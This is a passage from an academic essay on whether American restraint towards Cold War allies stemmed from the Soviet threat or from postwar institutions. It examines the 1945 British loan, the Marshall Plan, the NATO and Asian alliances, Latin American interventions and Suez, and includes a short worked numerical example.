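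Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) argued that a constant Soviet threat had produced constant American policy, whereas "absence of threat permits policy to become capricious". Other countries could rely on American protection because protecting them seemed to serve American security. But a superpower could defend its allies for forty years and overrule them throughout, so this claim is compatible with his earlier one. Together they suggest that the Soviet threat did more to keep the United States from abandoning its allies than to keep it from dominating them.

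To explain why Washington also bargained with its allies, supporters of the threat explanation have to add something to Waltz's theory. One possible addition is that allies matter as a group even if no single ally does. On Harrison's output figures for 1945, if France had joined the Soviet camp, the United States would still have produced more than three times as much as France and the Soviet Union combined. If Britain, Germany, Japan and Italy had joined as well, the Soviet camp would have produced about 90 per cent as much as the United States, and nearly twice as much at 1938 levels of output. These are extreme cases, because Moscow could hardly have captured all of this capacity intact, but they show why American strategists had worried since before Pearl Harbor about a single power controlling Europe and Asia.

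This restrains Washington in its dealings with France only if mistreating France would affect the other allies. That is plausible when allies consult each other, as they did in NATO, but less so when each deals with Washington separately. Here an institution strengthens the threat mechanism by turning a quarrel with one ally into a quarrel with several.

Geography may also matter. An airfield or a port can be hard to replace even when the local economy is small. A superpower might therefore treat a poor country with well-placed bases more carefully than a richer one without them.

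Supporters could also say that American officials overestimated their need for allies. This is consistent with Waltz's view that the distribution of power influences what states do without determining it. But if any concession to an ally can be explained by exaggerated fears, the explanation becomes almost impossible to disprove. Supporters would need evidence from the time that officials had such fears and acted on them.

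Gowa's argument is also in tension with the exit mechanism, which requires that allies can leave. She thinks bipolarity favours free trade partly because threats of exit are less credible in a bipolar world, and helping an ally grow is safer if it is unlikely to end up on the other side. The two arguments are compatible if an ally is very unlikely to join the enemy but might well refuse bases, declare neutrality or build its own bomb. Washington could then invest in the ally safely and still fear the consequences of offending it.

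### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the two explanations fit together, and they are no evidence about which cause was larger. Suppose the leading state can exploit an ally for a single gain of 100, perhaps by imposing harsh terms on a loan. The ally then cooperates less, which costs the leading state 10 a year from next year onwards. The leading state has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that it values something next year at 90 per cent of the same thing today. The total loss in today's terms is

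10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ...) = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

The gain of 100 exceeds the expected loss of 90, so the state benefits from exploiting its ally. If a rival creates a 20 per cent chance that the ally will defect, and defection would add a loss of 100 in today's terms, the expected loss rises by 20, to 110, and exploitation no longer benefits the state. If there is no rival but stronger institutions raise the yearly loss from 10 to 12, the expected loss is 12 × 9, or 108, which also exceeds the gain.

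| | Expected loss | If the gain is 100 | If the gain is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, weak institutions | 90 | Exploits | Exploits |
| Rival, weak institutions | 110 | Holds back | Exploits |
| No rival, stronger institutions | 108 | Holds back | Exploits |
| Rival and stronger institutions | 128 | Holds back | Exploits |

The last case resembles the Cold War. With a gain of 100, either the threat or the institutions would have been enough alone to restrain the powerful state. With a gain of 120, both would be necessary. With a gain of 300, even both together would fail, so the objection that Schweller and Glaser raise against institutions when the stakes are high also applies to the threat explanation.

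The other threat mechanisms would change different numbers. A shared enemy might reduce the gain from exploitation, say from 100 to 80, and the leading state would then hold back even if its allies had no chance of defecting and institutions were weak. The allies' contribution to American strength would increase the yearly loss if they stopped cooperating. If a rival raised that yearly loss from 10 to 15, and institutions increased it by a fifth as before, the institutions would add 27 to the total loss instead of 18. The rival's disappearance would then also weaken the institutions' effect, even if their rules stayed the same.

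The result in this example depends heavily on the government's patience. With a discount factor of 0.8, the basic loss falls from 90 to 40, and adding both the rival and the stronger institutions raises it only to 68. A government this impatient therefore exploits its ally in every case. Voters and legislators could affect the result if fear of a rival makes them willing to accept sacrifices now for security later.

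### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations differ most clearly over how a leading state will behave once it has lost its rival. In a recent version of the threat explanation, the Stimson Center's *A Free World That Works* argues that Washington built its system to rebuild allies and contain communism, and that the system has "outlived its strategic purpose". Ikenberry, who favours the institutional explanation, gives reasons for a dominant state to keep to shared rules even without a rival. Economic interdependence increases the need for coordination, and standing rules spare the state from bargaining with each country separately. After invading Iraq in 2003, for example, the United States had to persuade governments one by one to send or keep troops there, because it had not brought its main NATO partners into the war. Ikenberry also thinks that Americans' attachment to the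 rule of law at home inclines them towards rules abroad.

A new rival is an imperfect test because both the threat and institutional explanations could account for some recovery of restraint. Ikenberry expected China's rise to encourage Washington to strengthen institutions, both to influence China's behaviour and to protect American interests after the US lead had shrunk. The explanations should differ on who benefits. A state preparing for its own decline would want broad rules that included the rising power, while a state competing with a rival would favour the allies most useful against it.

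Both causes may also have operated at the same time. Restraint would then have weakened after 1991 but not disappeared, and it would have lasted longest where institutions were strong and the gains from breaking the rules were modest. The table gives the predictions for each cause by itself.

| | If institutions were the main cause | If the Soviet threat was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Restraint begins with the postwar settlement, before rivalry with Moscow dominates policy, and grows as institutions develop | Restraint begins or increases sharply once American officials see the Soviet Union as a rival, and varies with the tension |
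| Differences between alliances | Most restraint towards democracies in dense institutions with regular channels of influence | Most restraint towards allies that are valuable against the Soviet Union and able to leave; less towards dependent or unimportant ones |
| The years after 1991 | Consultation, rule-keeping and cost-bearing continue at much the same level while the institutions last | Consultation, rule-keeping and cost-bearing decline, and coercion becomes more common, perhaps after a delay |
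| Arrival of a new rival | No sudden change; any recovery comes through broad rules, which may include the rival | Restraint recovers, first towards the allies most useful against the new rival |

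## Did restraint begin before the Soviet threat?

American officials planned much of the postwar order while the Soviet Union was still their ally, so evidence from 1941 to 1951 can help test whether restraint began with the institutions or with the Soviet rivalry. The rivalry has no single starting date. The diplomat George Kennan's warnings from Moscow impressed officials in Washington in February 1946, but policy changed most visibly in March 1947, when President Truman asked Congress for $400 million to help Greece and Turkey resist communist pressure. The best evidence comes from Britain, which sought American help both before and after 1947.

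### What Roosevelt planned

In August 1941, four months before the United States entered the war, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a statement of aims that included self-government and freer trade. The *Text of the Atlantic Charter* also says that aggressive nations must disarm, pending "a wider and permanent system of general security". Trachtenberg points out that Roosevelt's draft called for disarmament without mentioning any wider system, and that others had to persuade him to add it, though many writers treat the Charter as the first sketch of a liberal order.

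Roosevelt preferred to leave peacekeeping to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China, which he called the Four Policemen. In May 1942 he told the Soviet foreign minister that all other nations should be disarmed, and he meant even France. He explained the idea to Stalin at Tehran in November 1943, in a conversation recorded in the State Department's *Bohlen Minutes*. If a country seriously threatened the peace, the four would send it an ultimatum and, if it refused, bombard and possibly invade it. Stalin objected that the small nations of Europe would not like this. Roosevelt also said he expected the United States to send only planes and ships to Europe, because he doubted that Congress would agree to send troops. Britain and the Soviet Union would have to provide the armies.

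This plan would have confirmed weaker countries' fears of domination and abandonment, which a leading state has to calm in Ikenberry's theory. They would have had no arms and little say over the policemen, and American soldiers would have gone home.

The United Nations, founded in 1945, gave small states seats in its General Assembly and added France to the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China as permanent members of the Security Council. But each permanent member could veto the Council's decisions, so the organisation could not enforce anything against the United States. Roosevelt had already told Stalin at Tehran in 1943 that Congress would not accept an international committee's decisions as binding.

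The Bretton Woods conference of July 1944 is better evidence of a liberal design, since its American planners wanted stable currencies and open trade. But the British economist John Maynard Keynes had hoped for an institution that would give large overdrafts to countries short of foreign currency, as Britain was sure to be, and the American government refused. According to Trachtenberg, Keynes was so angry by March 1946 that he drafted an article urging Britain not to join the new institutions, though colleagues talked him out of publishing it. Harry Dexter White, the chief American architect, admitted in 1948 that the institutions had achieved much less than he had expected.

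The main European currencies did not become freely convertible until the end of 1958. Trachtenberg, drawing on Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky, credits this to the dollars Washington had sent abroad for Cold War purposes rather than to the resources of the International Monetary Fund. American planners had designed the monetary system before the Cold War began, but it needed this spending to start working.

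Trachtenberg concludes that American leaders in these years mostly wanted a tolerable relationship with Moscow and had no plan for a club of democracies. The record of Roosevelt's talks supports him on security. He is less convincing on economics, because American officials pursued open trade for years before anyone spoke of containing the Soviet Union. His argument also concerns intentions, and an institution might restrain a government that never intended to be restrained. Ikenberry knows about the Four Policemen, and his later books describe the building of the order as a "rolling" process. The period he studies, 1944 to 1951, includes the start of the Cold War. The United Nations and the Bretton Woods institutions were created before the Cold War began, while NATO and the alliance with Japan, which gave weaker states their firmest guarantee against abandonment, came after.

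### How Washington treated Britain in 1945 and 1946

Under the wartime Lend-Lease programme, the United States had supplied its allies with weapons, food and materials without asking for immediate payment. On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan's surrender, Truman ordered officials to end the programme. According to Hansard, Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons on 24 August that his government had not expected the aid to last long, but had hoped for "consultation, and prior discussion". He said Britain's overseas spending was running at about £2,000 million a year, of which exports and other income, much of it temporary, would cover only £800 million.

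Truman denied that he had ended Lend-Lease to hurt the British. In *The President's News Conference* (1945), a transcript held by the Truman Library, he said that Congress had defined Lend-Lease as a weapon of war and that, as vice president, he had promised to stop it when the fighting stopped. The British were partly to blame for the lack of preparation. Moore, an Australian official, reported home in *Moore to Keane* that they had avoided talks about it despite repeated American requests since the German surrender in May. American officials began softening the order within days of Attlee's telephone call to Truman, according to *Effort to Ease Impact* (1945), a report in New Zealand's Manawatu Standard. The episode shows very little American consultation with an ally, but no attempt to exploit it.

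Washington was much more generous about the bill for supplies that Britain had already used. William Clayton, the State Department's senior economic official, argued in an August 1945 telegram that the settlement should not require Britain to find foreign currency for food and raw materials. He made an exception only for some fixed installations, which needed further study (Clayton, 1945). *Interim Lend-Lease*, a newspaper report, records that Truman told Congress in September that the allies could not repay most of their debt in dollars. The final settlement charged Britain $650 million for leftover supplies and surplus property and cancelled a debt of more than $20 billion. Britain could never have paid that debt, and American officials remembered the bitter quarrels over First World War debts. But a harsher creditor could have kept the claim as leverage, and Washington gave it up before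 it had a Soviet rival to worry about.

Keynes then went to Washington to ask for new money. A Federal Reserve memorandum covers the bargaining from September to December 1945. The yearly repayments below are calculated from the terms in the memorandum.

| | New money | Terms | Yearly repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Britain hoped for | $5–6 billion | A gift, or an interest-free loan over 50 years | Nothing, or $100–120 million |
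| American position in October | $3.5–4 billion | 2 per cent interest over 50 years, after five free years | $111–127 million |
| British counteroffer | $5 billion | $2 billion as a gift, the rest on American terms | $95 million |
| Agreement of 6 December | $3.75 billion | 2 per cent interest over 50 years, after five free years | $119 million |

Britain therefore got less money than it had asked for, and agreed to annual payments above the $100 million its negotiators had called their maximum. The Americans chose an interest rate of 2 per cent because it covered their government's borrowing costs. The loan was cheap for a bankrupt country, but the British had wanted compensation for their wartime sacrifices. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article on the British government's history blog, the Americans also sought "sweeteners", including longer leases on military bases and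 preferential access to airline routes and telecommunications networks.

The most damaging condition was convertibility. Within a year of the loan taking effect, Britain had to let foreigners who earned pounds through trade exchange them for dollars. This would break up the arrangements that steered trade towards Britain and its empire and away from American exporters. According to the Federal Reserve memorandum, the American side regarded ending Britain's special currency agreements with other countries as one of the main purposes of the loan, and thought Congress would reject a loan that did not end them. British negotiators protested until the morning of the announcement and then gave in.

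The Americans conceded least on convertibility, where they wanted most, but they gave way on other matters even though Britain had nowhere else to find so much money. They accepted a British formula for waiving interest in bad years. They dropped a proposed limit on how much Britain could repay each year to countries such as India, which had built up large holdings of pounds during the war. They also agreed that some British trade commitments would lapse after 1951. The Americans were thus bargaining with a much weaker partner two years before the Marshall Plan, which counts against any claim that restraint began only with the Cold War.

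Convertibility began on 15 July 1947 and lasted 37 days. Europe was desperately short of dollars, so holders of pounds rushed to exchange them. Britain drew $600 million of the American loan during those weeks, lost all of that money, and then suspended convertibility with Washington's reluctant agreement.

Britain fared worse on atomic energy. British scientists had helped build the bomb, and in November 1945 Truman agreed with the British and Canadian prime ministers that cooperation should continue. By the following spring, according to a State Department history, the British were complaining that cooperation was neither full nor effective. The Americans justified refusing fuller cooperation by citing their commitment to the United Nations, saying they should do nothing to endanger its talks on atomic energy.

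Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The bill had at first allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries, but the final version banned sharing civilian as well as military information, and passing on "restricted data" could carry the death penalty, as Andrew Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The senators had not seen the secret wartime agreement with Britain. The bill's sponsor, Brien McMahon, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such law if they had, according to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

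Ignorance is only part of the reason. While Congress was considering the bill, a Soviet defector in Canada exposed a spy ring that included a British atomic scientist. Fear of the Soviet Union therefore probably made Washington treat its closest ally worse in this case, because sharing secrets with Britain seemed to risk leaking them to the Soviets.

### What changed after 1947

George Marshall, the secretary of state, proposed a European recovery programme in June 1947, and Congress enacted it in April 1948. Britain received about $3.2 billion of the programme's $13 billion. This was a little less than the 1945 loan, but most of it was a gift.

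Marshall aid had conditions too. European governments had to plan their recovery together, and they needed Washington's consent to spend much of the money they raised by selling American supplies at home. But the Americans asked the Europeans to draw up the joint programme themselves, which gave the Europeans more influence than Keynes had won alone.

Trade policy changed even more. In the loan agreement, Washington had required Britain to stop discriminating against American goods. After 1948 it encouraged European governments to remove import quotas on one another's goods while keeping quotas on American goods. American exporters lost sales while American taxpayers financed the governments imposing the quotas.

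The European Payments Union of 1950 made this discrimination easier to sustain. Before it, a country usually had to balance its trade with each neighbour separately, because earnings in one European currency were of little use for buying goods in another. Each month the Union combined a member's surpluses and deficits with all the others into a single balance, which the member settled with the Union partly in gold or dollars and partly on credit. France could therefore use what it earned from selling to Germany to pay for goods from Belgium. It could buy from other members partly on credit, but it still needed dollars for American goods. Washington supplied $350 million to start the system, though the American Treasury disliked it. Five years earlier, Washington had made a loan conditional on rapid convertibility and equal treatment, both of which the Union postponed.

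The military commitment also grew. In 1943 Roosevelt had doubted that Congress would ever send troops to Europe except in a terrible crisis. The United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, and the Senate approved it by 82 votes to 13. This commitment was looser than it later became. Each member promised to take such action as it thought necessary if another was attacked, and Dean Acheson, Marshall's successor, assured senators that the treaty would not oblige the United States to send large forces. The joint command and four more American divisions came after the Korean War began in June 1950. The features that made NATO hard to leave therefore appeared when fear of the Soviet Union was at its height, as the threat explanation predicts.

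The United States continued to pressure its allies. In late 1950 it threatened to withhold combat troops unless the Europeans accepted the rapid rearmament of West Germany. The Europeans, especially the Germans, refused to cooperate, and the American government changed course. Trachtenberg argues that it backed down because it needed an effective counterweight to Soviet power in Europe and could not build one if it ignored the views of the people who would have to help provide it.

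Atomic cooperation does not fit the pattern, because the Soviet rivalry made Washington less willing to share control and information for several years before making it slightly more willing. In January 1948, with the Cold War well under way, Washington persuaded Britain to give up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb in exchange for limited technical information. Congress did not relax the 1946 law until October 1951, when Public Law 235 (1951) allowed certain restricted data to be shared with other nations. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and Britain was about a year from testing one.

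### The economic collapse of 1947

Both the Soviet threat and Western Europe's economic problems grew in 1947. After a severe winter, Western Europe was short of coal and food and was running out of dollars to import them. Some American officials saw this economic crisis as the main problem. Kennan's planning staff advised in May 1947 that communist activity was not the root of Europe's difficulties, and that American aid should aim at economic recovery. Clayton, who had helped to negotiate the British loan, wrote the same month that Washington had badly underestimated the damage done by the war. He also warned that the United States would lose its export markets if Europe collapsed.

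On this account, Washington became more generous because it learned from the convertibility crisis of 1947. Its negotiators had thought in 1945 that Britain needed a few years of credit before returning to normal trade, and the crisis showed that they were wrong. After such a failure, a government without a rival might also have replaced loans with gifts and let Europeans discriminate against its goods until they could afford to buy them. This seems to me a serious objection to attributing the change to the Soviet threat.

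But need alone does not explain where the money went. In September 1945, according to another newspaper report, *Interim Lend-Lease*, Truman asked Congress for $550 million for the United Nations relief agency, UNRRA, and asked it to consider a further $1.35 billion. The agency's largest recipients included Poland and Yugoslavia, which had communist-led governments. By 1947 Washington had stopped supporting UNRRA and wanted to control its own aid, although Poland was still very poor. Marshall's offer formally included Eastern Europe, but American officials expected Moscow to refuse, and Stalin made his neighbours refuse as well.

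The votes in Congress also suggest that fear of communism increased support for aid to Europe. The House of Representatives approved the British loan in July 1946 by 219 votes to 155. It approved Marshall aid in March 1948 by 329 to 74, even though the Republicans, who had mostly opposed the loan, had since won control of the House. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia a month before the second vote. Members may also have been responding to Europe's poverty, but that had been plain for most of a year before they voted.

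Economic collapse and the Soviet threat also worked together as causes. France and Italy had large communist parties, and American officials expected hungry voters to support them. Officials worried more about economic collapse because the Soviet Union might benefit from it, and more about the Soviet Union because Western Europe was so weak. The Marshall Plan's humanitarian, commercial and strategic motives therefore cannot be neatly separated.

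### Would Washington have done it anyway?

The best-known evidence that the United States would have pursued international cooperation without a Soviet threat comes from *NSC 68*, a secret strategy paper of April 1950 that Paul Nitze of the State Department largely drafted. *NSC 68* divides American policy into containing the Soviet Union and developing a "healthy international community", which the United States "would probably pursue even if there were no Soviet threat". It attributes American support for the United Nations and most of the country's international economic activity to the second aim, and says this aim underlay the effort to restore Western Europe as much as containment did.

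The passage carries some weight because Nitze had no obvious reason to include it. Acheson later said the paper was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government into responding to the Soviet danger, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's “Bludgeon”*. An author with that aim would probably attribute everything to the Soviet threat. But officials like to think their country acts from more than fear, and Nitze was guessing in 1950 about a world he could not observe. He may also have been unusual. Trachtenberg generally denies that American leaders thought about building an order, but he names Nitze as perhaps the only major policymaker of the period who consciously did.

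The same section adds that polarised power made a healthy international community "more than ever necessary to our own strength". This suggests that the Soviet threat increased the effort even if it did not create the aim. And a country can support international organisations without restraining itself towards their members. The paper gives the inter-American system as an example of the constructive policy, but the United States intervened in countries that belonged to that system.

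Christopher Layne argues in *The Peace of Illusions* (2006) that American expansion had economic and ideological roots older than the Cold War. Policymakers believed that American prosperity needed open foreign markets, and that American institutions would be safe only in a world of broadly similar states. They therefore wanted a dominant position in Western Europe whether or not the Soviet Union threatened it. In Layne's view, the Soviet threat made this policy easier to sell at home but did not cause it.

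If Layne is right, the threat explanation overstates Moscow's role in bringing American power to Europe, but that does not explain why the United States restrained that power. The motives he describes fit the British loan very well, since Washington used Britain's bankruptcy to open markets and seek bases. They fit the European Payments Union less well, because it kept American goods out of European markets for years. Layne could answer that Washington accepted a short delay to secure open markets later, and American officials did say this. But they had rejected similar British pleas for delay in 1945. Older ambitions may explain why the United States wanted to lead Western Europe, while the Soviet rivalry, together with the lessons of 1947, explains why it became willing to give up so much more to do so.

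### What the timing can establish

The sequence counts against the strong version of the institutional explanation, in which the wartime institutions produced American restraint. Truman still ended Lend-Lease after the Bretton Woods agreement, and Congress still cut off atomic cooperation with Britain after the United Nations had begun its work. The institutions that did most to reassure allies came later.

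This evidence counts less against a weaker version of the institutional argument, in which institutions restrain a state gradually. The new organisations had hardly begun work in 1946, and two years would be too short to test their effect even if nothing else had changed.

The United States also showed moderate restraint before it faced a Soviet threat. It cancelled an enormous debt and gave way on several terms of a loan that Britain could hardly refuse. Some of this restraint may have come from wartime friendship, which would probably have faded, and some from an expectation that Britain would soon be a good customer again.

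Even the British loan of 1946, supposedly a case from before the Soviet threat, owed something to the rivalry, because some members of Congress supported it as a way of keeping Britain out of the Soviet orbit. The larger change of 1947 and 1948 followed a growing threat, an economic collapse and the visible failure of the previous policy. The threat best explains the choice of recipients, the majorities in Congress and the troops. Economic learning may have mattered as much for the switch from loans to gifts and the tolerance of trade discrimination. The order of events cannot show how far Washington would have gone if Europe had collapsed and the Soviet Union had posed no danger.

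## Why did the same rivalry produce different treatment of different allies?

By the early 1950s the United States was competing with the Soviet Union almost everywhere, yet it treated its allies very differently. It shared a military command with the Western Europeans, dealt with Japan and South Korea separately, and helped overthrow governments in Latin America. The rivalry was common to all these regions, so it cannot explain the differences by itself, but it could help explain them if some allies were worth more in the competition than others.

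### One alliance in Europe, several in Asia

Between 1951 and 1954 Washington signed separate defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. John Foster Dulles called these allies "spokes on a wheel", with the United States as the hub. In 1954 the United States also joined the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), but only two of its eight members, Thailand and the Philippines, were in Southeast Asia. NATO's treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, while SEATO's treated one only as a threat to peace and safety. SEATO had no unified command, and American officials disliked even its name because it invited comparison with NATO.

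Separate treaties made Asian governments easier to dominate, because allies in a common organisation can compare the terms they are offered and refuse them together. The Canadian government wanted a North Atlantic treaty partly so that it would not have to face the United States alone.

Ikenberry argues that Washington gave Asian governments less influence because it wanted less from them. In Europe it hoped to unite the western half of the continent, anchor West Germany and support moderate governments. It could do none of this by giving orders, so it accepted some limits on its freedom. In Asia it had fewer aims and was more completely dominant. Ikenberry sees the Asian treaties as a glimpse of a "neo-imperial" order built on client states and special relationships.

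In this account, the leading state accepts restraint in return for cooperation. That brings Ikenberry close to the threat explanation, because much of what Washington wanted from Europe was help against the Soviet Union. An American defence official made a similar calculation at the time, warning that copying NATO in Asia could reduce American freedom of action "without compensating military advantage".

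Hemmer and Katzenstein (2002), in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?*, quote this official but think his reasoning is incomplete. The United States was so much more powerful than either region after the war that the difference in power between its European and Asian allies was small by comparison. American officials expected the Europeans to become great powers again and the Asians to stay weak. Hemmer and Katzenstein trace these expectations partly to identity, since the officials saw Europeans as members of their own community and Asians as foreign and often inferior.

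The debates over the two treaties support this explanation. Supporters of NATO spoke constantly of a common civilisation, while supporters of SEATO hardly ever did. William Clayton, who had helped negotiate the British loan, told the Senate that he hoped for an Atlantic union of countries that shared American ideals of freedom and were "composed of the white race". Military need alone also doesn't easily explain why the Korean War led to a stronger joint command in Europe but to nothing similar in Asia, where the fighting was.

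Identity cannot be the whole explanation either. Britain and France belonged to SEATO, but Washington did not want to work with them there as it did in NATO, because it did not want to be associated with their colonies. Hemmer and Katzenstein acknowledge this and add that Portugal, a dictatorship, got into NATO because it owned the Azores, which had valuable air bases. Hatch (2022), in *European integration, Asian subordination*, likewise uses both identity and political power to explain why allies were treated differently.

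In *Powerplay*, Cha (2010) argues that Washington's main motive in its Asian alliances was control. Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan both hoped to recover territory from the communists, and Washington feared that one of them would start a war and draw in the United States. Cha argues that separate, unequal alliances gave Washington the most control over such "rogue allies". With Japan, Washington wanted to keep an exclusive hold over the region's one major power. Cha's later book, also called *Powerplay*, describes the result as "an informal empire of sorts in Asia". In this account, the alliances restrained the weaker partners, and the Soviet rivalry made Washington want more control over them because a war in Asia would divert forces from Europe.

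Yasuhiro Izumikawa, in a 2020 article on the origins of these alliances, objects that Washington did want a multilateral alliance in East Asia. Eisenhower's National Security Council repeatedly returned to the idea after the separate treaties were in place, and the government pursued it until the early 1960s. Izumikawa thinks the Asian allies' choices mattered at least as much. A treaty with Washington gave each of them far more security than treaties with one another could, and the stronger that tie became, the less they needed their neighbours. Japan was reluctant to join a Pacific pact in 1950 and 1951, and Australia and Britain objected to the proposal.

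If Izumikawa is right, the separate treaties are weak evidence that Washington set out to dominate Asia. But a government can want its allies to defend one another without wanting to give them a say in its own decisions. One reason it might want them to defend one another, according to *‘We need allies and collective security’*, a paper published by the Australian National University, is that allies that commit themselves to collective defence show their protector that they are willing to fight. Whatever their origin, the separate treaties left Asian governments without a common forum in which to resist American pressure.

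### Coups and invasions in Latin America

O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) provides the most systematic count of American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. She found 64 covert attempts and six overt ones between 1947 and 1989. Overt attempts used publicly acknowledged military force, while covert ones could involve assassinating a leader, sponsoring a coup, manipulating an election or secretly helping dissidents. O'Rourke sorts the attempts by purpose, and the table counts the cases she lists under each. It leaves out two covert operations, in Syria and Grenada, that Washington abandoned before carrying out.

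| Purpose | Covert attempts | American-backed forces took power | Overt attempts | American-backed forces took power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive: overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance | 23 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Preventive: stop a government from becoming a threat, for example by joining a rival alliance | 24 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Hegemonic: keep a weaker state subordinate within the region | 17 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
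| Total | 64 | 25 | 6 | 4 |

Every hegemonic case was in Latin America or the Caribbean. In Guatemala in 1954, the CIA organised a revolt that forced out the elected president, Jacobo Arbenz, whose government had taken land from an American fruit company and worked with local communists. In 1965 President Johnson sent more than 20,000 troops to the Dominican Republic, saying he wanted to prevent another communist government in the region after Cuba's.

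O'Rourke argues that security, more than ideology or business interests, drove these operations. If so, the Soviet rivalry was a cause of American coercion. Washington suspected that Guatemala might drift towards Moscow, and it used a coup instead of leverage because it could replace the government with little effort. O'Rourke thinks such an operation requires a lasting conflict over policy and a plausible alternative government. Ryan Grauer, reviewing her book in Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable 13-3*, notes that covert attempts were most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democracies and American allies.

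The institutional explanation is not much better here. Latin America had the Rio Treaty two years before Western Europe had NATO, and the 1948 charter of the Organization of American States forbade members to intervene in one another's affairs. A book discussed by the Modern War Institute argues that such rules discouraged open intervention, because a government that broke them looked hypocritical and lost credibility. Washington therefore turned to covert methods. The rules did more to change how it removed governments than to stop it from removing them.

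Secrecy also weakens the argument that the openness of American democracy reassured allies, since presidents used covert action to avoid public debate. Congress could not restrain operations it did not know about, and it did not investigate them thoroughly until the 1970s.

Washington also interfered in the politics of its main allies. O'Rourke lists France, Italy, Japan and Portugal among the targets of preventive operations. These cases differ greatly from the coup in Guatemala. In Italy and Japan, for example, the CIA secretly funded the governing parties so that they would keep winning elections. This was milder than an invasion, but secretly influencing who governs an ally is still a form of domination, and it is easy to overlook in accounts of restraint based on treaties and summit meetings.

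### How the Soviet Union treated its allies

The Soviet Union also had one peer rival and a group of weaker allies, so bipolarity should have encouraged similar behaviour in Moscow. In November 1956, after Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, Soviet troops crushed the revolt there and killed some 2,500 Hungarians. In 1968, Czechoslovakia's reformers relaxed censorship and loosened the Communist Party's control. They promised to stay in the pact, hoping to avoid Hungary's fate, but the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded in August.

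Two years before that invasion, President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told the United States to remove its troops, which it did. France remained a member of the alliance, but it had openly rejected American military leadership in the middle of the Cold War, and Washington accepted this.

Johnson could accept France's withdrawal from NATO's integrated military command because France was a democracy whose voters did not want to live under Soviet rule, and it would probably still have fought beside the United States in a war. Soviet leaders could not be so confident of their allies. Many Eastern European governments had come to power with the Red Army's help, and free elections would probably have removed them, so even a reform that looked harmless might have led to the loss of an ally. Restraint is less risky for a leading state when its allies want to be in the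 alliance.

Soviet treatment of allies varied too. In October 1956 Soviet troops moved towards Warsaw because Poland's Communist Party was about to choose a leader without Moscow's approval. Some Polish units prepared to fight, the new leader promised to stay in the Warsaw Pact, and the Soviet leadership backed down. Romania refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia and publicly condemned it, but its Communist Party kept firm control at home, and Moscow left it alone. Even a dictatorship could tolerate some disobedience if using force looked risky and the ally's loyalty, or at least its political system, seemed secure.

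The two superpowers differed most in Europe. Soviet leaders invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to protect a political system in their own region, and Johnson had sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 for a similar reason, though far fewer of them. The United States was a democracy both when it showed restraint toward France and when it intervened in the Dominican Republic. Democracy may have been necessary for American restraint in Europe, but it was not enough to produce restraint everywhere.

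### Did NATO's rules limit Washington?

Trachtenberg accepts that NATO made the American commitment to Europe more permanent. He doubts that NATO stopped Washington from doing what it wanted, and attributes American restraint to the allies' political weight instead.

The dispute over German rearmament in 1950 fits his argument well. West Germany was still under occupation, but Washington could not raise a German army without willing Germans. The European Defence Community, which failed in 1954, is a similar case. No NATO rule required the Eisenhower administration to accept the French legislature's vote against it, but the administration could not merge the French army into a European force without French consent. NATO did give France a formal veto over West German membership, since the alliance admits new members only by unanimous agreement. Washington could in principle have avoided this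 veto by arming West Germany under a separate treaty, but it needed France as well as Germany.

The Suez crisis of 1956, which Waltz used to show that a superpower could overrule its allies, began when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed to attack Egypt, and attacked without telling Washington. The attack caused a run on the pound, and Britain needed to draw dollars from the International Monetary Fund. The American government blocked this until Britain agreed to withdraw from Egypt. Within days of that agreement, the fund approved a package of about $1.3 billion.

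NATO's rules restrained neither the British and French nor the Americans over Suez. Egypt lay outside the area covered by the treaty, the British and French had not consulted the Americans, and the Americans used another institution, the International Monetary Fund, to coerce Britain, their closest ally. The Soviet rivalry was one reason for the pressure, because Eisenhower feared that the attack would drive Arab and Asian governments towards Moscow. Britain was much more valuable to the United States than Egypt, but it was unlikely to leave the Western camp over Suez, while many of the governments watching had not joined either bloc. Rivalry can thus lead a leading state to treat a loyal ally more harshly to win over undecided countries. Washington had some justification, since it was opposing an invasion rather than exploiting Britain, and it soon repaired the relationship. In 1958 Congress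 relaxed the atomic secrecy law again, this time enough to allow close cooperation with Britain on nuclear weapons.

During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, the Soviet Union threatened Western access to the city, and the United States planned its response with Britain and France in a body outside NATO called LIVE OAK. According to Trachtenberg, the United States was prepared to act alone if the other two refused to join it. It had already set up a separate American command in Europe for this purpose, because it believed NATO's integrated command would not let it act unilaterally. The separate command shows that NATO's procedures did constrain the use of NATO's own forces, since the Americans would not have needed it otherwise, and that a rich state could pay for a way around them. Trachtenberg instead treats it as evidence that NATO hardly constrained Washington. Western access was never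 cut off, so nobody found out whether an American president would have risked war without British and French support.

West Germany did worse in 1963 than in 1950, accepting that it would not have nuclear weapons of its own. Jervis gives NATO much of the credit for this, whereas Trachtenberg uses the case as his main example of Europeans deferring to Washington because they feared what it might do if they refused. Both influences could have been at work, since NATO's protection made a German bomb less necessary and Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection. West Germany could resist in 1950 because Washington wanted it to provide an army. In 1963 Washington wanted it to forgo a weapon instead, and West Germany depended on American troops to defend its border and West Berlin.

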